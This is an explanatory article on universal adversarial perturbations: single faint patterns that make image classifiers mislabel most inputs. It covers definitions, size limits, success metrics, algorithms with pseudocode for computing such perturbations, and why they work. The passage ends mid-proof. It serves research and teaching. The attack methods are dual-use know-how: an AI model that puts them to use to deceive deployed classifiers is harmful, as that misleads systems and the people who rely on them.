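# Universal adversarial perturbations: how one change to many inputs misleads a neural network classifier

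## What is a universal adversarial perturbation?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed change that alters a classifier's answer on most of the inputs it is added to. For an image classifier, the change is a faint pattern the size of the whole image that raises some pixel values by a few units and lowers others. If the same pattern is added to a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a teapot, the network will probably change its label for both, while a person will see almost no difference in either picture. The pattern is also called an image-agnostic or input-agnostic perturbation.

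Universal perturbations are of practical interest because an attacker can compute one before seeing the input it will be added to, as Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They are also of theoretical interest because it is odd that one direction of change should affect a network in much the same way for thousands of unrelated pictures.

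### From pixels to boundaries

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one brightness value for each pixel in each of three colour channels. Mathematically the list is a vector $x$, a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network maps that point to $K$ raw scores, one for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

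$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that class. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the network predicts the first class with 87% confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to all three logits would not change them.

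All the points that receive the same label form a decision region. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, a surface on which two classes tie for the highest logit. In a linear classifier, where $z_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is flat, and the vector $w_i - w_j$ stands perpendicular to it. That perpendicular direction is the boundary normal, and it is the shortest way across. From a point $x$ in region $i$, the distance to the boundary with region $j$ is

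$$\frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2}$$

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the normal can point in different directions near a picture of a dog and near a picture of a bus. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey of the field by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), explains that the smallest change that takes an input to its nearest boundary is still perpendicular to the boundary where the change meets it.

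"Smallest" needs a measure of size. The usual one is the $\ell_p$ norm of a vector $v$ with $n$ entries:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, this is ordinary straight-line length. As $p$ grows, the largest absolute entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the $\ell_\infty$ norm is that entry. The vector $(3, -4, 0)$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4. An $\ell_\infty$ bound allows every pixel to change, but only by a small amount, whereas an $\ell_2$ bound caps the total change and allows it to be concentrated in a few pixels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information* that neither norm perfectly measures what a person can see. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and enforce.

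### From one input to most inputs

Research began with perturbations made for a single image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the shortest vector $r$ that makes the classifier label $x + r$ as $l$ while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Using approximate optimisation, they found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". Such a vector is an input-specific perturbation because it is computed for one image, and a new image requires a new optimisation.

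Szegedy and colleagues described their examples as "somewhat universal", but they meant universal across models. An image altered to mislead one network often misled others, including some trained on different data. This effect is now called transfer, and it is separate from whether one perturbation works on many images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, came closer to the idea of a universal perturbation. The 2013 paper had described adversarial examples as improbable pockets scattered densely through the input space. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued instead that what matters is the direction of the perturbation. In a linear model, adding a perturbation $\eta$ to $x$ changes the score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \eta$, which does not depend on $x$. They concluded that adversarial perturbations "generalize across different clean examples".

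In their simplest experiment, a logistic regression, which is a linear model for two classes, told handwritten 3s from handwritten 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the most damaging perturbation for such a model moves each pixel by the full allowance, in a direction set by the sign of that pixel's weight and the image's class. Every 3 therefore gets the same pattern, and every 7 gets its negative. With an allowance of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. This is nearly a universal perturbation, but one fixed vector could not have fooled the model on both digits, because a push that carries the 3s over the boundary moves the 7s deeper into their own region. For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each input, which left open whether a single vector could mislead a network on many inputs.

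Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, answered that question and gave the phenomenon its name. Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the inputs come (in their case, natural photographs), and let $\hat{k}(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to $x$. They looked for a vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi$$

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat{k}(x) \neq \hat{k}(x+v)\big] \geq 1 - \delta$$

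$\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation $v$, and $\delta$ is the largest share of inputs on which it may fail. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, $v$ must change the label of at least 80% of inputs. $v$ does not depend on the input $x$, which Park and colleagues call the only technical difference from an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

Nobody can optimise over all natural photographs, so researchers compute $v$ on a sample, called the base set, and then measure its effect on images not used to compute it. If the base set contains only one image, the result is an input-specific perturbation. The 2016 team tested on 50,000 held-out photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, one vector per network changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels.

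The condition on labels compares the classifier's label for the perturbed image with its label for the clean image, not with the true label. Suppose a network mistakes a wolf for a husky, and the perturbation changes its label to "wolf". The attack counts as a success on this image, although the network is now right. Many descriptions, including the survey by Chaubey and colleagues, use the term "misclassification", which is approximately correct when the classifier is accurate on clean images but becomes less so as that accuracy falls.

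Park and colleagues remark that no success rate is a natural cutoff for calling a perturbation universal, and that the choice depends on context. Many different vectors can meet the conditions for the same network, because a perturbation only has to be small enough, not the smallest possible.

A targeted universal perturbation has to do more: it must send inputs to one class $t$ that the attacker has chosen. Wang and colleagues keep the limit on size and replace the condition on labels with

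$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat{k}(x+v) = t\big] \geq 1 - \delta$$

An untargeted perturbation is free to scatter inputs over any classes at all.

These definitions are still in use. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacks against image-captioning models, restates the 2016 condition almost unchanged, although its text refers to "all natural images" and its formula requires only most of them. Universal perturbations have since been applied to more tasks. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites extensions to object detection and segmentation (assigning a class to each pixel), and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) adds text classification and image retrieval.

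### How small is small?

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $\xi = 10$ for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so no value could change by more than 10. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of an image is its largest pixel value, which averaged about 250 in their test set. For the $\ell_2$ norm they set $\xi = 2{,}000$, compared with an average image norm of about 50,000. In both cases the perturbation's norm is about 4% of the average image's, and the researchers call the result "quasi-imperceptible".

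However, the two limits are not interchangeable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, contains 150,528 values. A perturbation that changes each value by 10 has an $\ell_2$ norm of $10\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3{,}880$, nearly twice the $\ell_2$ limit. Fooling rates measured under different norms therefore come from attacks of different strengths.

The allowance of 10 became a convention, and Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) still used it seven years later in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. Wang and colleagues allowed a much larger change in their tests on handwritten digits, up to 0.8 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the limits differ this much, a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the size limit used.

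### Counting successes

Researchers mainly use two measures of a perturbation's success. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The targeted success rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the classifier then assigns to the target class.

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, the classifier puts 100 in the target class before the perturbation is added. The perturbation changes 850 labels, so the fooling rate is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Afterwards 600 images are in the target class, including 90 that started there. The targeted success rate excludes the 100 images that started in the target class, since the attack didn't need to move them. The perturbation moved 510 of the other 900 into the target class, so the targeted success rate is $510/900$, or about 57%. The remaining 340 label changes didn't serve the attacker's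 aim. Of these images, 330 moved between non-target classes and 10 left the target class.

This way of counting targeted success is the one that Weng and colleagues give in their comparison. Others count differently under similar names:

- *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports the share of all perturbed images that the network assigns to the target. In the example that is $600/1{,}000$, or 60%. Park and colleagues define their success rate over all inputs as well.
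- *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) requires that the label both change and match the target. Over all 1,000 images, that gives $510/1{,}000$, or 51%.

The same perturbation on the same set of images can therefore score 51%, 57% or 60%. This matters more when there are fewer classes. With ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, a perturbation that does nothing still scores about 10% if images already in the target class are counted. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it scores about 0.1%, which is negligible.

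### Noise, patches and backdoors

A universal perturbation misleads a classifier far more often than random noise of the same size, although it can look like mere texture when magnified for display. Random noise with an average of zero has no preferred direction, so its expected effect on a linear score is zero, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with input-specific perturbations on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the models they targeted.

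An adversarial patch is limited to a small area, but the attacker may change the pixels there by any amount, so anyone can see it. A universal perturbation, by contrast, covers the entire image and is faint everywhere. *CaptionFool* describes a patch attack called Patch-Fool, which tailors the patch to each image and can confine the whole change to as little as 1/196 of the input. An attacker could also use one patch on many images, which would make it input-agnostic, but it would still fall outside the 2016 definition whenever the change exceeds the limit $\xi$.

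Backdoor triggers are easy to confuse with universal perturbations, because a trigger is also a fixed pattern that makes a network assign many different inputs to one class. But to plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with training, for instance by adding the trigger to some of the training images and giving them the label he wants, so that the network learns to associate the two. A 2025 presentation by Vassilev for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists backdoor poisoning among training-time attacks, separately from attacks on a finished model. A universal perturbation requires no tampering, and the 2016 experiments attacked standard image classifiers without changing their weights.

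## How is one perturbation computed for many inputs?

The fooling rate is hard to optimise directly because it counts changed labels, and a slight change to the perturbation usually leaves that count the same, so the gradient is zero. Most methods therefore optimise a smoother quantity that tends to rise with the fooling rate. They differ mainly in which quantity they use and what the attacker needs to compute it.

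### The 2016 algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbation from small pushes, each of which takes one image across its nearest decision boundary. They found each push with a method for single images introduced in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015).

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear around the current point. It can then use the distance formula for linear classifiers, with the gradients of the logits in place of the weight vectors. For an image $x$ with label $c$, it estimates the distance to every other class $k$:

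$$d_k = \frac{z_c(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_k(x) - \nabla z_c(x)\|_2}$$

It then picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and takes the step

$$r = \frac{z_c(x) - z_l(x)}{\|\nabla z_l(x) - \nabla z_c(x)\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla z_l(x) - \nabla z_c(x)\big)$$

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logit for "husky" is 1 higher than for "wolf" and 2 higher than for "sled", and the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 1 and 4. Dividing each logit gap by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 1 and 0.5, so DeepFool steps towards "sled".

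Because the real boundary is curved, one step may not cross it. DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new point and steps again until the label changes, then lengthens the total push by 2% to move the image clear of the boundary. The procedure is greedy and, according to the DeepFool paper, may miss the shortest push.

The universal algorithm starts from $v = 0$ and goes through the base set one image at a time:

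1. Compare the classifier's labels for $x_i$ and $x_i + v$. If they differ, $v$ already fools this image, so move on to the next one.
2. If they agree, run DeepFool from $x_i + v$ to find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
3. Replace $v$ with $v + \Delta v_i$.
4. If $v$ now exceeds the size limit, project it back, which means replacing it with the closest vector that respects the limit. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit this clips every entry to the range from −10 to 10. Under the $\ell_2$ limit it shortens $v$ without changing its direction.
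5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the base set. Stop if it has reached the target $1 - \delta$, and otherwise make another pass.

The algorithm needs repeated passes because a push that gets one image misclassified can stop another from being misclassified. DeepFool leaves an image barely across the boundary, where a later push or a projection can easily bring it back. The loop is not guaranteed to reach its target. The result also depends on the order of the images. Five shuffles of the base set gave five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and these were nearly perpendicular, with no two having a normalised inner product above 0.1.

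The base set was 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average. These are the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported for six networks, on the base set and on the held-out validation images:

| Network | $\ell_\infty$, base set | $\ell_\infty$, validation | $\ell_2$, base set | $\ell_2$, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
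| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The two rates never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points, so the perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the ones used to compute them. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

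Universal perturbations do seem to need to be much larger than perturbations made for a single image. The average DeepFool perturbation on GoogLeNet had about 0.19% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, while the universal perturbation was allowed about 4%, roughly twenty times as much. That ratio somewhat overstates the extra size needed, since a smaller universal perturbation might also have worked.

The fooling rates in the table partly reflect the limits of the algorithm, so they don't reliably rank the networks by robustness. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 78.3% of images, a much lower rate than for CaffeNet. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports fooling VGG-16 on 98.4% of images under the same limit. One possible reason for the lower rate is that each push is the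 shortest in the $\ell_2$ norm, and clipping it afterwards to fit an $\ell_\infty$ limit can remove much of its effect.

### Gradient descent on an average loss

A simpler approach has since become common. It drops the search for individual boundary crossings and treats the perturbation like the weights of a network, to be trained on small batches of images. Park and colleagues use it to send images to a target class $t$. They minimise the average cross-entropy loss, which for a target class is the negative logarithm of that class's probability:

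$$\min_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_t(x_i + v)$$

The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident that every perturbed image belongs to $t$, and it changes smoothly with $v$. The procedure, mini-batch projected gradient descent, takes a few lines:

```
input: classifier, base set X, target class t,
       size limit ξ, step size η, batch size B

v ← 0
repeat for a fixed number of passes:
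    shuffle X and split it into batches of B images
    for each batch:
        g ← average over the batch of the gradient of
            −log p_t(x + v) with respect to v
        v ← v − η · g
        v ← project v onto the set of vectors with norm ≤ ξ
return v
```

Differentiating the loss for one image shows what a step does:

$$-\nabla_v\big[-\log p_t\big] = (1 - p_t)\left(\nabla z_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla z_j\right)$$

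The bracket is a direction that raises the target's logit relative to a weighted average of the others, with the most weight on the classes that currently have the highest probabilities. The factor $1 - p_t$ scales each image's contribution. If the classifier already gives an image a 99% probability of being in class $t$, the factor is 0.01, and at 1% it is 0.99. An image's influence therefore fades gradually as its probability of being in class $t$ rises, whereas the 2016 algorithm skips images that are already fooled.

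Park and colleagues tried a grid of step sizes and batch sizes and found similar results as long as the step size was not extreme and the optimisation ran long enough. They settled on batches of 128 or 256 images and at most 100 passes.

For an untargeted perturbation, the attacker replaces $t$ with each image's own clean label $y_i$ and climbs the loss instead of descending it:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i + v)$$

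The only changes to the pseudocode are that $t$ becomes $y_i$ and the minus sign in the update becomes a plus. But the weighting now favors the wrong images. Each image contributes with strength $1 - p_{y_i}$, which is tiny for an image still assigned to $y_i$ with high confidence and close to 1 for an image that is already mislabeled. The loss also has no upper limit, so the average can keep rising while the fooling rate stays the same. Some implementations use only the sign of the averaged gradient, which at least keeps the steps from shrinking at the start.

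### What survives the averaging

Every image in the batch has its own gradient, and these gradients can point in different directions. Suppose each is the sum of a part that all images share, of length 1, and an individual part of length 10, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. A single image's gradient is almost entirely its individual part, so the cosine of its angle with the shared direction is about 0.1. Averaging over $n$ images leaves the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the individual part to $10/\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine rises to 0.37 with 16 images, 0.85 with 256 and 0.995 with 10,000.

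Real gradients are less regular and change as $v$ grows, but the mechanism is the same. Patterns that help with one image and hinder another cancel out, so the final perturbation's effect must come from features that push many images the same way. If the classifier didn't already have this shared weakness, the average gradient would shrink towards zero and the method would find no effective perturbation.

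Park and colleagues tested what is lost as the base set grows. Using ten broad ImageNet classes, such as birds and trucks, they gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class and changed the label to match. For example, a dog with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones. The new network can do well only if the perturbations contain patterns that help to recognise the classes in ordinary images.

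The new network reached 74.5% accuracy with perturbations computed for one image each, 34.3% with a base set of 16 images, and 19.1% with 256 images. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations became easier to recognise as the base set grew, and with about 64 images or more, a person could make out bird-like shapes in the magnified "bird" pattern. It seems that a perturbation for one image uses many faint cues that suit that image, and that averaging discards most of them and leaves a few coarse ones that work on almost any image. Part of the fall in accuracy may instead have occurred because a pattern that recurs across many training images is easy to memorise.

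The variety of the base set affected accuracy less than its size did. Accuracy was 23.2% with a mixed set, 23.9% when the team restricted the set to one broad class, and 27.1% when they restricted it to a single ImageNet class such as terriers.

### Training a generator instead

Gradient descent on pixels produces one perturbation per run. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a second neural network, a generator, to produce perturbations. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a pattern the size of an image. The attack scales the pattern to the permitted magnitude, adds it to a training image and feeds the sum to the classifier under attack. It then backpropagates the error through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, to update the generator's weights. The generator does not receive the image as input, so it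 has to learn patterns that work on images in general.

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) takes much the same approach but adds a loss term that rewards variety. The method adds two different perturbations to the same image and trains the generator to increase the difference between the classifier's two outputs. Without such a term, a generator can end up producing the same few patterns whatever its random input.

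Both teams also avoided the weighting problem of the untargeted cross-entropy loss. The NAG loss is $-\log(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the clean label $y$. Its gradient with respect to that label's logit is $p_y$, so it is largest on images that the perturbation has not yet fooled. Hayes and Danezis minimise the difference between the log-probability of the clean label and that of the most probable other label, and ignore an image once the other label is more probable.

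The gains over the 2016 algorithm were real but uneven. NAG used 10,000 training images and the same $\ell_\infty$ limit. Averaged over 100 generated perturbations, it fooled GoogLeNet on 90.4% of validation images, compared with 78.9% for the 2016 algorithm, but on VGG-16 it scored 77.6%, slightly below the older figure. Hayes and Danezis write that they consistently outperform earlier methods. Their own results under the $\ell_2$ limit don't quite bear this out: on ImageNet, the 2016 algorithm gave VGG-19 a validation error rate of 88.6%, compared with 86.0% for the generator. (These are error rates, measured against the true labels, and not fooling rates.)

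Training a generator requires the classifier's gradients and a supply of images, as gradient descent on pixels does, but it takes longer. The trained generator can then produce as many perturbations as the attacker wants. This variety does not appear to make the perturbations less effective. On small images from ten classes, Hayes and Danezis measured an error rate of 66.1% for a generator trained on one fixed random input and 66.6% for one trained on fresh random inputs.

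### Disturbing a hidden layer

Labels are not strictly necessary. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the classifier's output and tried to disturb one of its early layers as much as possible, on the assumption that the disturbance would carry through to the label. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of that layer. For a small $v$,

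$$f(x + v) - f(x) \approx J(x)\,v$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel value. They looked for the $v$ that maximises the total disturbance over a batch of images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p = \xi}\ \sum_{x \in X} \|J(x)\,v\|_q^q$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 2, the answer is the leading singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the Jacobians, which is the input direction that this matrix amplifies most. The power method finds it by multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescaling the result, and repeating. The vector gradually approaches the most amplified direction. For VGG-19 and 64 images, the matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, but the method never stores it because automatic differentiation computes the products directly. Khrulkov and Oseledets used $p = \infty$ and, in most tests, $q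 = 10$. With $p = \infty$, each round ends by replacing every entry of the vector with its sign, so the perturbation raises or lowers each pixel value by the full 10 allowed.

This approach needs gradients but very few images. A batch of 64 gave a fooling rate of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, and 16 images were enough for 56% on VGG-19. In the same paper's comparison, the power method reached about 60% in roughly one minute with 32 images, while the 2016 algorithm reached about 20% after ten minutes with 128. However, the power method's fooling rate levelled off at around 63% as more images were used, well below the 77.8% that the 2016 algorithm had reached on VGG-19 with 10,000. The method maximizes the disturbance of an early layer, which only roughly predicts whether the label will change, and using more images doesn't make it a better predictor. The objective also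 doesn't include a class, so it can't be used to choose a target label.

Recent papers build on the idea. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many pixels may change. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) attacks neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. One of its attacks moves the perturbation in the direction of the average gradient, and another computes a universal direction in one step from the second-moment matrix of the individual samples' gradients.

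### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the classifier's outputs cannot compute gradients directly, but can estimate them by finite differences. This means changing the perturbation slightly in some direction, querying the classifier again and measuring how much its output changes. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) uses such estimates to find one perturbation for a set of images from the same class.

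Evolutionary search needs no gradient, not even an estimated one, so it can optimize the error rate directly instead of a smooth substitute. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations and scores each by the share of images it makes the classifier get wrong, minus a penalty if it exceeds a size limit that tightens over time. High-scoring perturbations become parents. A child takes each pixel value from one parent or the other at random, and mutation replaces a few of the values with random ones. The search runs for 64 generations on batches of 64 images. It switches to a new batch every four generations because switching every generation made the scores too noisy.

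The search requires many queries, since 50 candidates, 64 images and 64 generations come to about 205,000 classifications. The perturbation cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. In the run that the paper illustrates, the misclassification score rose only from 0.516 in the first generation to 0.547 in the last, which is a rise from 33 errors to 35 on a batch of 64 images. Evolution mostly made the noise fainter, reducing its norm from about 110 to about 40 without lowering the error rate. The paper compares its result with an earlier evolutionary attack but not with random noise of the same final size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the search.

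### How many images does it take?

Zhang and colleagues ran several methods with 10,000 and with 500 training images, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10. Their own method, DM-UAP, deliberately makes the optimisation harder. For each batch, it slightly adjusts a copy of the network's weights, and then the images, to make the network more certain of the clean labels. It then updates the perturbation to raise the adjusted network's loss on the adjusted images. The method allows larger adjustments on each successive pass. A perturbation that relies on an accident of the exact weights or images gains little from this training, so the method more strongly favours perturbations that exploit shared weaknesses.

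The table gives fooling rates on the network used to compute each perturbation. The average covers AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Method | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | GoogLeNet, 500 images | Average, 10,000 images | Average, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm (rerun) | 55.0% | 15.9% | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| Plain mini-batch gradient method | 86.1% | 55.4% | 91.7% | 60.4% |
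| DM-UAP | 93.3% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 92.3% |

The first row probably understates the 2016 algorithm, because the rerun falls well short of the original results on GoogLeNet, which were 78.9% with 10,000 images and over 30% with 500. Even those original figures are lower than the plain mini-batch method's. The plain method's sharp drop with 500 images may be partly due to fewer updates as well as less data. The paper's settings, 20 passes in batches of 125, give 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but only 80 with 500. DM-UAP did well under the same settings but took longer, needing 2 hours and 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes for the plain method.

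Some methods compute a perturbation without any real images. Chaubey and colleagues call these methods data-independent in their survey. One earlier example optimises against synthetic images of each class. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, use the unfinished perturbation as its own training data. They had noticed that a network assigns different regions of a perturbation to quite different classes, such as "brain coral" and "puck", much as it might with regions of a busy photograph. At each step they add random noise to the current perturbation, cut out random regions, enlarge them and treat them as images. They then change the perturbation to make the activations in the network's convolutional layers as high as possible, giving extra weight to the regions where the perturbation has had the least effect so far.

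This method requires a network's gradients, but no photographs or labels. On the same five networks, the fooling rate ranged from 81.4% on GoogLeNet to 96.3% on VGG-16, averaging 89.95%. The two papers' results are only roughly comparable, but comparing them suggests that using 10,000 real photographs raises the fooling rate by about six percentage points.

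## Why does one direction cross the boundary for so many inputs?

Universal perturbations are easy to explain in a linear classifier, because adding $v$ to any image shifts its logits by the same vector, $Wv$. Each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of one class.

The size of the shift depends on how well $v$ lines up with the weights. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values, the perturbation raises or lowers each of them by 0.03, and the weights of two classes differ by 0.05 at every pixel, in either direction. The gap between the two logits then changes by the sum of 1,000 terms, each plus or minus 0.0015. If the sign of every pixel change matches the sign of the weight difference, the terms add up to 1.5. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the gap typically changes by $0.0015 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.05. The aligned perturbation therefore has about 32 times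 the effect of a typical random one with the same norm.

The aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, $n$, even though the largest change to any one value stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. The random effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the aligned effect is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, it is nearly 390 times as large.

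With only two classes, one vector can move at most one of them across the boundary, as with the handwritten 3s and 7s. With more classes, a vector can raise one class's logit relative to all the others. If the vector is large enough, only the images already in that class keep their labels. In a linear classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, the fooling rate would be 99.9%.

A deep network has no fixed weight difference, because the gradients of its logits change from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are still close enough to linear near any given image for the linear explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper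 concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result rules out a single linear piece, but neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, in which case small changes would still add up much as they do in a linear model.

For one perturbation to work on many images, the slope of the classifier's output around a picture of a dog, for example, must resemble the slope around a picture of a teapot. Even perfect linearity around each image would not guarantee this.

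### Boundary normals that share a few directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this resemblance in CaffeNet, one of the six ImageNet networks they attacked in 2016. They first compared perturbations with the same $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000. Vectors in random directions fooled the network on only 10% of images, whereas the optimised universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%. The sum of all the input-specific perturbations for the base set also did much worse than the optimised vector.

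If the boundary normals at different images were unrelated, no single vector could do much better than random noise, because a vector that worked on a few images would be a random direction for the rest. To make the classifier mislabel a typical image, random noise needs a norm of about $\sqrt{d}$ times the image's distance from the boundary, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For these photographs that is about 20,000, ten times the norm of the universal perturbation.

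To measure how closely the normals align, the team took many images and computed the smallest input-specific perturbation for each, which points along the boundary normal. They scaled each perturbation to length 1 and stacked them as the columns of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of that matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the normals' combined squared length lies along each. For a linear classifier with two classes, all of that length would lie along the first direction. If the normals were unrelated, the singular values would fall off slowly. CaffeNet's fell off quickly, so a fairly small number of directions accounted for much of the combined squared length.

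The team then drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 directions and added it to images they had not used to find those directions. It fooled the network on 38% of these images, nearly four times the rate for a random vector drawn from all of the roughly 150,000 directions.

A rough calculation shows why the rate might stop near that level. The norm of 20,000 needed with random noise implies that a typical image lies about 50 units from its nearest boundary. A random vector of length 2,000 has a component of only about 5 along any given normal, which is far too small to cross. If the vector comes from a 100-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, the component is typically about 200. That is four times the distance to the boundary, but half of the time the component points away from it. If all the boundaries were flat and all the images 50 units away, about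 40% of images would cross. The match with 38% is partly luck, since real distances vary, the normals don't lie wholly within 100 directions, and an image pushed away from one boundary may cross another. The optimised perturbation does better because the algorithm chooses the direction within the subspace, including its sign.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats this account, describing universal perturbations as a sign that the normals to the boundaries around different inputs lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.

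### A theorem for flat boundaries

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned the observation about normals into a theorem. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that takes $x$ to its decision boundary. To simplify the formulas, the paper sets the length of $r(x)$ to 1 for every input, so all other lengths are multiples of the distance to the boundary.

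The theorem has two assumptions. One is that nearly every $r(x)$ lies close to a subspace $S$ with $m$ dimensions, in the sense that its projection onto $S$ has a length of at least $1 - \xi$. (Here $\xi$ is the allowed misfit of the normals, not the limit on the perturbation's size.) The other is that the boundary behaves as if it were flat: whenever $|r(x) \cdot v| \geq 1$, the label changes at $x + v$ or at $x - v$. Under these assumptions there is a vector $v$ with

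$$\|v\|_2 \leq \frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta(1-\xi)}$$

that changes the label of at least a share $1 - \delta$ of inputs when one either adds it or subtracts it. The number $e$ is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.

The proof picks $v$ at random and shows that a random choice is good enough:

1. Draw $v$ from the sphere in $S$ whose radius $\rho$ equals the bound.
2. Fix one input $x$. Since $v$ lies in $S$, only the part of $r(x)$ inside $S$ affects the product $r(x) \cdot v$, and that part has a length of at least $1 - \xi$.
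3. A random unit vector in $m$ dimensions has a component of typical size $1/\sqrt{m}$ along any fixed direction. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the component is no smaller than $\delta/\sqrt{em}$.
4. Multiply that component by $\rho(1 - \xi)$. The result is 1, so $v$ or $-v$ takes $x$ across the boundary with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
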